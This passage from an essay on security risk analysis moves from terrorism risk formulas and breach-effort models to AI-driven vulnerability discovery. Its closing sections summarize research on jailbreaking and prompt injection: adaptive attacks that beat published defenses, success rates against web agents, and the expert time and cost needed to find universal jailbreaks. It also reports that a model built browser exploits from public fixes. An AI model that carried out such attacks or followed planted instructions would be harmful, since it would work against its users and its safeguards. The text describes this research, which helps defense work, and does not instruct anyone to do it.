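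Zero trust adds a shared weak point. Every request depends on the policy engine and the software that carries out its decisions, so an attacker who controls them can grant access to anything. NIST also warns that an intruder who read the stored access rules would learn which accounts are worth stealing.

Defenders can make the layers less dependent on each other. Mandiant recommends keeping backups that nobody can alter and managing them with accounts separate from the company's main log-in system. An attacker who takes over that system then still has to break into the backup accounts. Separation costs money and slows daily work. Defenders also have to find the shared weak points first, and their list of those may be incomplete too.

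### Harm that nobody can undo

Recovery helps only if the damage can be repaired. A company can restore encrypted files from a backup, and a bank can hold large transfers for a day so it has time to cancel a fraudulent one. But the State Department could not make the leaked cables secret again, and a developer can't recall an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) once they are public. If a saboteur blows up the refinery's column, the owner can rebuild it but can't bring back anyone killed in the explosion.

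Even repairable systems may not recover fully. Ross and colleagues compare a resilient system to a human body, which can't always return to its earlier state of health after an injury. Their minimum goal is to restore the system's most essential functions.

For irreversible harm, H may be only a few minutes, the time it takes to copy a file or open a valve, so cutting the median dwell time from 14 days to one would make no difference. Defenders can sometimes ensure that one successful attack is not enough to cause the harm, for example by requiring two people to approve an action. They can also limit how much is at stake. If the State Department had divided its 250,000 cables equally among 50 compartments, an account with access to one compartment would have exposed only 5,000, though that leak would still have been permanent. When a single successful attack can cause unacceptable and permanent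 harm, the defender has to prevent it and needs some idea of how likely it is.

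## Can the risk from an attacker be given a probability?

The refinery's engineers could say that an unnoticed flood in the column would happen about once in a thousand years, and the owner could weigh that figure against the price of another alarm. Governments want the same kind of figure for attacks, because they can't protect every port and power station equally well. In the years after September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to get one from a formula:

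Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In this formula, *threat* is the probability that somebody attacks a target, *vulnerability* is the probability that the attack succeeds, and *consequence* is the loss if it does. If a port has a 2 percent chance of being attacked each year, an attack has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would cause a $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

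The formula works well for natural hazards. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), forecasters used it for floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century, and DHS's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes were close to the state of the art. For a river flood, the threat is how often the water reaches a given height, and the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that height.

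Reactor engineers developed a related method, probabilistic risk assessment, which divides possible accidents into sequences of events and estimates a probability and a loss for each. Norman Rasmussen, who led the first large study to use it, cautioned in 1976 that the method treated failures as random. He wrote that this assumption is "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

### Two doors

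Suppose a building has a front door and a back door. Past break-ins suggest that an attacker will try the front with probability 0.9 and the back with probability 0.1, and either attempt succeeds half the time. The chance that an attack succeeds is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The owner fits a much better lock to the front door, which cuts the success rate there to 0.05. The same sum now gives

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

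The owner's estimate that the risk has fallen by about four-fifths is right only if attackers still choose the front door nine times in ten. They did so when both doors were equally weak, but an attacker who notices the new lock can use the back door and still succeed half the time. If a fraction *s* of the front-door attackers switch, the true success rate is 0.095 + 0.405*s*, which can be anything from 0.095 to 0.5. We can't estimate *s* from the record of past break-ins. The same calculation would be right for two sea walls and storms that come from the east nine times in ten, because storms don't change direction when a wall is strengthened.

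*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) also objects that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose a building's guard is away one day in ten, and attacks always succeed on those days and always fail on others. If somebody attacks on one day in ten, multiplying the two averages gives one success in 100 days. But an attacker who waits for the guard to leave succeeds every time, or ten times in 100 days.

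An analyst can make the arithmetic work by defining vulnerability as the chance of success on the days when attacks happen, which here is 1. That number depends on the attacker's patience as well as on the building, so nobody can measure it by testing the doors. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in 2010 that multiplying the three terms was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, although it still considered the terms a sensible way to organize information.

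### The bioterrorism assessment

The Department of Homeland Security's 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment ranked 28 disease agents by risk to guide federal spending on biodefense. It used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of a scenario, from a group's decision to attack, through its choice of agent and target, to the harm done. Dozens of experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' choices.

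In 2008 a National Research Council committee advised the Department of Homeland Security not to base decisions on its bioterrorism risk assessment until the department had corrected the assessment's faults. These included mathematical errors, needless complexity and the treatment of terrorists' choices as random. Terrorists watch American defenses and adjust, so the committee argued that the probability of their choosing a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

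*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, by five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), uses the September 11 attacks as an example. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another small one to it using airliners, and multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant.

Multiplying small probabilities can be valid, but it is a mistake to treat an attacker's choices as random. If a group makes five choices with ten options each, there are 100,000 combinations, and their average probability is one in 100,000. A group that compares the combinations will pick one of the few that serve its purpose best, so the probability isn't spread evenly among them.

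DHS answered with a letter and a technical note by two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. Of seven leading experts polled, five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for analyzing terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to add other methods to these. The seven may not have been familiar with the 2006 assessment, so their answers support the general approach more than DHS's use of it.

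Ezell and von Winterfeldt argued that experts who cannot put an absolute probability on an attack can often still rank attacks by likelihood. For instance, many would judge a radiological attack more likely than a nuclear one because it is easier to carry out. The two analysts proposed estimating attack probabilities given the current defenses, and estimating them again whenever the defenses change. In a 2010 *Risk Analysis* paper, they and three coauthors argued that this is not fundamentally different from estimating probabilities for natural or engineered systems.

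In principle, the experts could deal with the two doors by estimating again, because they would lower the 0.9 once the new lock was in place. But the owner wants to know which lock to buy before buying it, so the experts need a new estimate for every set of measures under consideration. With 20 possible measures, there are more than a million sets (2²⁰).

### What the attacker can find out

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, doubted that experts could make such estimates at all. One reason is that an estimate can become wrong once the attacker learns it. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker sees the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two because they are well defended and the bottom two because they are too difficult, the two attacks the experts thought most likely have a probability of zero.

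Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, everyone agrees that attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for each. B looks better to an attacker, so a conventional analysis leads the defender to expect B and spend all the money on defending against it.

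But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A. Defending only B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending both saves 576,000. The table extends the calculation to other attackers, using Brown and Cox's figures. In the last row, the attacker picks A if both attacks would work.

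| What the attacker can find out | Expected deaths if the defender protects only A | Only B | Both, more lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probability of attack A is 0 in the first row, 0.4 in the second and 0.3 in the third, so a defender who doesn't know which row applies has no single probability to use. Brown and Cox recommend the defense with the least bad worst case. Here that is protecting both targets, which results in 60,000 extra expected deaths if the attacker knows nothing. The defender still has to list what an attacker might learn.

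Records of past attacks can also mislead. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, 46 percent of 1,100 type A attacks succeeded, compared with 11 percent of 1,011 type B attacks, so the defender strengthens the protection against A. The attackers know that they sent nearly all their elite members on type A attacks:

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
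| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups, and the defender has just given them a reason to switch to it.

Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Both replies are correct. They show that the formula can't be trusted in general, but not how often it goes wrong in practice, and neither side compared the methods on real attacks.

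The two sides agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Ezell and von Winterfeldt accepted that attack probabilities are by far the hardest numbers to assess, that they change with the defenses, and that game theory may be valuable. The committee accepted that probability theory suits the task and that event trees could still be used alongside other models. Brown and Cox accepted that the conventional method suits natural hazards and engineered systems, and that it gives the right answer about terrorists who can learn little before they attack.

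They still disagreed about whether experts can guess an attacker's choice well enough to decide where money should go. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of DHS, had already halved the weight given to threat in some of its grant programs, from 0.20 to 0.10, so that the results would depend less on such guesses.

### Letting the model choose the attack

Cox and the 2008 committee recommended models that calculate which attack the attacker would choose. In the simplest kind, an analyst finds the attacker's best attack against each possible defense, then picks the defense against which that attack gains the attacker the least.

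The new lock reduced an attacker's chance of success at the front door by 0.45. If the owner could instead split that improvement evenly between the doors, the chance would be 0.275 whichever door the attacker chose. Under the original formula, the even split is almost three times as risky as the single lock (0.275 against 0.095). But if the attacker always finds the weaker door, the risk is 0.275 with the even split and 0.5 with the single lock. The single lock is the better purchase only if fewer than about 44 percent of front-door attackers would switch doors.

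Such a model replaces a guess about what attackers will do with assumptions about what they want, can do and know. The committee's report, published by the National Academies, notes that these models assume a rough symmetry between attacker and defender. A group that cares more about symbolism than casualties may not behave like the attacker in a model that counts only deaths. One easy route that the analyst forgot can also overturn the result, as it can with Schneier's attack trees.

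The model also can't be used to determine how often anyone will attack. The committee told DHS to remove the stage of its event tree that estimated this frequency, calling it a distraction. Without that stage, the model estimates the risk *if* somebody attacks, which is useful for choosing between defenses but is not a yearly rate like the one for the refinery.

### Effort instead of time

Some reliability specialists had tried to get closer to a rate by changing the unit of measurement. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993) that the Orange Book's grades reflected how a system was built and could not be used to estimate how often intruders would get in. They wanted a security measure equivalent to the mean time between equipment failures.

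Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring the attacker's *effort*, which could combine time, money, skill and experience, because time alone was inadequate. A system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, and an attacker may practice for months on a different machine before spending a few seconds on the real one. A bribe takes hardly any time, but a larger one is more likely to work. The Common Criteria's score for attack potential also combines several kinds of resources, but Littlewood and colleagues wanted a probability they could check against actual breaches.

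In the simplest case, an hour of effort is always equally likely to produce a breach. If a breach takes *m* hours of effort on average, the chance that the system withstands *h* hours is

P = e^(−h/m)

If a breach takes an average of 50 hours of attacker effort, a system has an 82 percent chance of withstanding a 10-hour attack and a 14 percent chance of withstanding a 100-hour one. To estimate breaches per year, the owner also has to know how much effort attackers will spend. Attackers would breach the system about four times a year with 200 hours of effort, and about 40 times with 2,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues don't address how much effort attackers will spend, because it depends heavily on the system's surroundings and is hard to find out.

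To check whether breaches follow such a pattern, researchers have to observe a good many of them. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, reported a pilot experiment by Littlewood's group and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. For a later study, *Security intrusion process* (1997), Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson of Chalmers invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and continuously recorded what they did. From this and similar experiments they concluded that an attack has three phases:

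1. *Learning.* The attackers are still finding out about the system. A breach is unlikely and mostly a matter of luck.
2. *Standard attack.* They try methods that other people have already worked out, and breaches are much more common.
3. *Innovative attack.* They have used up the known methods and have to invent new ones, so breaches become rare again.

In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson reported that the times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, as the formula assumes. This suggests engineers could treat routine break-ins much like equipment failures. But the researchers derived the three phases from the same experiments, so the data illustrate the hypothesis more than they test it.

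Effort is a reasonable measure when many similar attackers use known methods. Suppose 100 students each spend 40 hours attacking a system and break in 80 times between them. The average is 50 hours per breach, with a statistical error of roughly 11 percent. Next year's students will probably do about as well if the system and the known methods stay the same.

A more secure system gives the researchers fewer break-ins to count. If the same students never got in, their 4,000 hours would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the average time per break-in is above about 1,300 hours. Littlewood and colleagues therefore advised starting with systems that need only modest security. Even that estimate applies only to students like these, because a single inventive attacker may know a method that none of them would have found.

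The estimate also fails when attackers share a method. Suppose one person spends 2,000 hours finding a new way in and publishes a program that 1,000 others use to break in after half an hour each. The average effort per breach is then about 2.5 hours, roughly 1/800 of what the first attacker needed. The formula assumes that each breach leaves the next one just as difficult. That assumption is just as doubtful for the hours testers need to jailbreak an AI model (find an input that gets it to do what its safeguards forbid), because other users may be able to copy the input in seconds.

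## Can AI now find every software flaw before attackers do?

Security engineers adopted attacker models and assumed breach partly because they thought nobody could find every flaw in a large program. In April 2026, Mozilla challenged that belief in *The zero-days are numbered*, whose title refers to flaws that have no fix available yet. Mozilla had just released fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. It wrote that defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all". If Mozilla is right, engineers may be able to claim completeness again, at least about software.

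### Mozilla's argument

Mozilla had long considered a browser without exploitable flaws unrealistic, so it tried to make attacks so expensive that only groups with almost unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those groups would not waste one on an ordinary target. Firefox runs each website in a *sandbox*, a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker usually needs a second flaw to get out. Mozilla has adopted Rust, a programming language that prevents certain common flaws, but it can't stop work to rewrite decades of older code. It also uses *fuzzers*, programs that feed the browser junk input until something crashes, but these test some parts of the code much better than others.

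Expert researchers read the code and reason about it to find flaws that fuzzers miss. Few people can do this, and the work is slow. That favored attackers, who could put months of expert effort into a single flaw while Mozilla had to protect the whole browser. Mozilla is optimistic because a model, Mythos Preview, can now do the expert's work. Its engineers had found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find but the model can't. Once defenders can easily find every flaw an expert could, an attacker gains much less from months of effort.

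Some commentators expect future models to discover entirely new kinds of flaws that no human could find, but Mozilla doubts it. An elite researcher could have found every flaw its engineers had seen, and people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether each part is correct. However, Mozilla cautions in a footnote that programs may outgrow human understanding as AI writes more of the code. Flaws may then become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve, so Mozilla wants critical software to remain comprehensible to people.

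Schneier (2026) agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favors defenders, assuming they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

The weakest step in Mozilla's argument is the assumption that a model able to find every kind of flaw will find every flaw, since it may still miss many individual flaws of each kind. If Mythos Preview caught 90 percent of the flaws in the code, its 271 finds left about 30 behind. A second search would leave about three if the misses were random, but all 30 if the model always overlooks the same flaws. Knowing that the number of defects is finite also doesn't help anyone decide when to stop looking, because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no flaws remain.

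### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can give a rough idea of what a search for flaws has missed. If one searcher finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m

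Suppose one searcher finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 20 on both lists. The second searcher found a fifth of the flaws the first one found, so its 80 are probably about a fifth of all the flaws, which makes the total about 400. If 76 were on both lists, the total would be only about 105, and the two searchers together would have found nearly all of them.

Before AI models could find software flaws, there was little overlap between the flaws that different people found. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day attacks from a private group they call BUSBY, and counted how many of the underlying flaws other people found and disclosed. The average flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the group found it. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers and counted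 how often a different person or team reported the same one.

| Flaws | Period covered | Share that somebody else also found |
|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's collection | 90 days | under 1% |
| BUSBY's collection | One year | about 5.7% |
| BUSBY's collection | 14 years | 40% |
| Severe flaws in Firefox | First report to public fix | 14% |
| Severe flaws in the Chrome browser | First report to public fix | 10.8% |
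| Severe flaws in the Android phone system | First report to public fix | 21.9% |
| Flaws of at least medium severity in OpenSSL, an encryption library | First report to public fix | 2 of 57 |

Neither study measured the overlap perfectly. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that BUSBY's collection is small and may be unusual. Its data also would not show a spy agency that found one of the flaws and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues could observe rediscovery only until a flaw became public, because after that nobody has much reason to report it again. Their overall rate of 12.7 percent would probably be higher over a longer period. They had already corrected that rate, because their first version counted some duplicates from the same person or from Google's automatic testing system.

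Ablon and Bogart suggested that the overlap was low because flaws may be very common, very hard to find, or both. If flaws are common, fixing one does little to stop an attacker, as in Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian. Eric Rescorla similarly questioned in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) whether the search was worth the effort.

AI could raise the overlap a good deal. Herr and colleagues observed that many rediscoveries come from people who use similar or identical tools. If Mozilla and a criminal search Firefox with the same model, most of what the criminal finds will already be on Mozilla's list. That is very good for Mozilla, but it makes the fish-counting formula misleading, because the formula assumes that the searchers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two copies of one model might agree on 95 percent of their finds because they tend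 to find and miss the same flaws, and the estimated total would then be much too low. To estimate how many flaws remain, a defender needs a second searcher who works differently.

### What later searches found

Two weeks after the first announcement, Mozilla's engineers were more cautious, acknowledging in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May, that they had not yet found all the latent flaws in Firefox. They had fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271 from Mythos Preview, outsiders had reported 41, and Mozilla had found the other 111 itself. Roughly a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview, a third from other AI models, and a third from older techniques such as fuzzing. Earlier testing had missed two of the flaws that Mozilla described publicly, which were 15 and 20 years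 old.

An earlier search shows how much the results can depend on who runs the search. Anthropic reported that its older model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla then built its own search system around that model and found many more. The count of 22 therefore didn't measure how many flaws Firefox contained, or even how many Opus 4.6 could find.

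In November, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated these flaws as high severity and that OpenAI suggested fixes. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI also concluded that 30 known flaws were more serious than previously thought. Even a complete list of flaws can therefore lead engineers to fix the wrong ones first if it underrates how serious some of them are.

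What the 81 flaws mean for Mozilla's claim depends on their age, which EconoTimes does not give. There are two extreme cases:

- *All 81 were already in the code in April.* Mozilla rated 180 of its 271 flaws as high severity, so the April search found at most 180 of 261 such flaws, or 69 percent. A better searcher might have found the rest.
- *All 81 entered the code after April.* They then show nothing about how thorough the April search was. But Firefox's developers would have added about a dozen serious flaws a month that Mozilla's own checks did not catch.

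The truth is probably somewhere in between. New flaws would need a different remedy from old ones, because no single search can find a flaw that nobody has written yet. In May, Mozilla planned to have models check every change as developers submit it. If developers added 20 serious flaws a month and this check caught 95 percent of them, one a month would still reach users, so the software would never stay free of serious flaws for long.

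People were still finding serious flaws in Firefox seven months after Mozilla's announcement. *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), dated October 13, credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with reporting at least six high-severity flaws and other outsiders with at least five. *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026), dated November 17, adds two that Mozilla found itself. These Mozilla security advisories list who reported each flaw but not when it entered the code, so they don't settle the question either.

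The number of advisories can't show whether Firefox is running out of flaws, because Mozilla has changed how it counts them. For Firefox 150, the April release, it grouped 316 flaws under three entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It now publishes a separate entry for each flaw. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) add in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that software makers don't have to list flaws they discover themselves, which makes such counts a poor measure of security.

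Totals for the whole industry have the same limitation. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier (2026) quoted a social media post's claim that people had found, in the previous month, 3 percent of all the critical software flaws ever recorded. Even if that figure is right, the surge could mean either that few flaws are left to find or that searchers have found only a small fraction of them.

A fairer test would be to keep a copy of the April version with all its fixes and give it to a searcher with a different method and a large budget. Every serious flaw found in that copy would be one that Mozilla had missed. If successively stronger searchers found fewer such flaws, that would support Mozilla's forecast. The forecast sets no date by which defenders will have found everything, so the 81 flaws can't refute it. Herley complained that security claims in general can't be refuted either.

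### What a fix tells an attacker

A defender who finds a flaw first must still meet Schneier's condition that the fix reach users. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so attackers can often see a fix before most users receive it, an interval known as the *patch gap*. The published fix shows roughly where the flaw is, and users still have the flaw until they receive the update.

The research group Epoch AI tested how much this helps an attacker. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the test, which used GLM 5.3, an *open-weight* model, meaning one that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The model could use only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. It produced working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. An attacker could have used them to steal files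 and saved passwords from a user who merely visited the attacker's web page.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. These figures exclude preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including a realistic test environment, and an attacker would also have to pay for some of that, but only once.

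Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. This suggests that a browser's defenses can make a difference, but Ament and colleagues caution that the attempts might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger model.

The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. Six months after Mozilla wrote about finding every flaw, a freely available model had built an attack that relied on one Mozilla had not yet fixed.

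The danger of publishing a fix depends on whether users install it before attackers can build an attack from it. If a fix becomes public *G* days before users install it, and building an attack takes *A* days, attackers have *G* − *A* days to use the attack. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose fixes become public evenly through the week and everyone installs the update on the day it comes out. An attacker who needs two days can then exploit 71 percent of the fixed flaws before users update (5/7), and one who needs 12 hours can exploit 93 percent (6.5/7). In practice, many fixes are unsuitable for an attack, but many users also take longer to update.

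Finding flaws faster can therefore make this part of the problem worse, because a month with 423 fixes gives attackers far more hints than a month with 25. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them more quickly from test versions to the public release. Keeping all of the program's code secret would not solve the problem, because models are getting better at examining the finished program to work out what changed. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows.

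Defenders have a head start. The companies with the strongest models have given some software makers early access to them. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months during most of 2025. A software maker thus has perhaps half a year to find and fix the flaws the best new model can detect before anyone can run a similar model without supervision. That may be enough time for Mozilla, with more than 100 people contributing code to the effort, but too little for a volunteer who maintains a small library alone.

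### Ruling out a whole kind of flaw

A single change can sometimes deal with a whole class of flaws, as Anderson pointed out, so engineers don't always have to find them one at a time. In recent years, outside researchers sent Mozilla several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox that all relied on the same weakness. Mozilla changed the browser's architecture to remove that weakness instead of fixing each escape separately. Mozilla reports that when its engineers later read the logs of their AI search, they saw the models try this route many times and fail.

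Proof can also rule out a whole kind of flaw. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic ran the project with a partner, Theorem. A computer checks each step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. People had needed 20 person-years to verify seL4. AI has thus greatly reduced the labor that held back proofs of code in the 1980s.

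In some cases Claude had to repair flaws in a library before it could complete the proof, because the proof cannot succeed while the code contains a flaw of the kind it rules out. Once the proof succeeds, nobody has to keep looking for that kind of flaw in that code, as they would after an ordinary search, provided the proof's stated conditions hold.

Those conditions can be narrow. For RISC-V chips, for example, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from a library, which carry out one sequence of instructions at a time, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. If that size were 1,000 bytes, the proof would cover more than 10²⁴⁰⁸ inputs, far more than anyone could ever test. But it would not cover an input of 1,001 bytes, and it leaves out several other things that matter to an attacker:

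- A real application may use the library in ways that the test program does not.
- Many applications run several threads at once, and unlucky timing between them can cause errors that never occur in a single thread.
- Some serious flaws involve no memory error. A program can send one customer's records to another customer without crashing.
- The hardware may behave in ways that the proof's model omits, as with Spectre.

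Engineers can remove some of these limits by proving more properties. But each property needs an exact definition, which is much easier to write for a library that unpacks image files than for a browser. Firefox runs programs written by strangers on millions of websites, so somebody would have to spell out everything those programs must never be able to do.

### Which completeness claims look more realistic?

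AI has done most to support a modest claim, that a particular version of a small component contains no flaw of an exactly defined kind. Engineers could already make such claims about seL4, but they may soon be able to afford them for much of the shared code on which other software depends. New versions of the code would also be less of an obstacle than in the 1980s, because a model that can write a proof cheaply can probably revise it cheaply too.

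Before each release, a software maker could also try to find every flaw that a given model can find with a given budget. It could then claim that the release is safe from attackers with those limits, and unlike Mozilla's forecast, this is a claim other people can test by running the model themselves. Suppose Mozilla had claimed that nobody with GLM 5.3, a working test environment, $1,000 and two days could break into a newly released Firefox. Epoch's experiment would have refuted that claim six times. The claim would also need an expiry date, since the next model may find more flaws.

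A complete list of the flaws in a program as large as Firefox still looks out of reach. Mozilla may well have removed most of the flaws that attackers would have used, which would be a great improvement. But nobody can confirm that the last flaw is gone, and developers change the code every week. Even a flawless browser would not stop an attacker who tricks someone like Joan.

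## Do harms caused through an AI system's users fit the security pattern?

People can trick an AI model with words alone, much as the attacker tricked Joan. A user can jailbreak the model to get help that its safeguards forbid. An outsider can use *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, so that the model acts against its user. This is most dangerous with *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by browsing, sending messages or running programs. A model can also harm people when nobody is trying to trick it, for instance by giving a frightened person bad medical advice.

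An adaptive source of harm chooses among the ways a system can fail, adjusts to safeguards, and learns from earlier attempts. The table shows how these properties apply to each of the three groups.

| Source of harm | Selects among failure routes | Responds to safeguards | Learns across attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuser who wants forbidden help | Yes, including which company's model to use | Yes, by rewording the request or changing models | Yes, and may publish what works |
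| Outsider who plants instructions | Yes, including which pages and agents to target | Yes, by rewriting the planted text | Yes, especially with a copy of the agent to practice on |
| Ordinary user | Rarely on purpose | Sometimes, by rephrasing after a refusal | Little, and seldom for others to use |

People who misuse an AI system and outsiders who plant instructions for it to follow are adaptive attackers, so the security pattern fits the harms they cause. Most harm to ordinary users should be analyzed using the safety pattern.

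### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Researchers often test an AI defense by running a fixed collection of known attacks against it. Such a collection is a threat list and, like other threat lists, may be incomplete. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how misleading these tests can be by attacking 12 published defenses, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. They chose a method of attack to suit each defense. Their automated attacks adapted to the results, and more than 90 percent of them succeeded against most of the defenses.

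Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep an agent focused on its user's request. Spotlighting sets trusted text apart with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the outside material. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defenses.

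More than 500 people also took part in an online contest to beat the defenses and produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. People succeeded in every scenario that Nasr and colleagues set them, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

These results show that the defenses can fail, but not what resources a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. They also tested each defense separately, whereas AI companies usually combine several.

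In a newer study, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use websites on 360 harmless imitations of malicious pages, which they built based on ten real websites. The attacker knew how each defense worked but could not see inside the models, and had up to ten rounds to improve each attack. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as typing into a fake log-in page or downloading a file. On average, about 92 percent of attacks succeeded, both against 10 defense setups for agents that see only screenshots and against 11 for agents that can also read a page's code.

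Some defenses hold up better. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that adaptive attacks could defeat earlier jailbreak detectors, one of which then caught almost nothing. The paper's own detector still caught 85 percent of adaptive attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old model. But the same researchers designed both the detector and the attacks, and others may find better ones. Even if the 85 percent holds, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 80 percent chance of getting at least one past the detector (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

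### How much effort does a jailbreak take?

AI developers no longer promise that their models have no jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its strongest models, calls them "an endemic issue". OpenAI is most concerned about *universal jailbreaks*, which each work for many different forbidden requests. It expects that some exist for any model of this kind and tries to make them slow and expensive to find, so its safety claim is about attackers with limited time and money.

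The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effort needed to jailbreak a model in experts' working time. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, AISI reports that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. For requests related to biological weapons, however, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), who works at AISI, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He attributes such gains to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were not generally much harder to jailbreak.

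Later figures, for cyberattacks, are no higher. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for the successor model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. We can't infer a trend from these numbers because companies defend some subjects more heavily than others and testers had different kinds of access.

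The nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones on four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one subject, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
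|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

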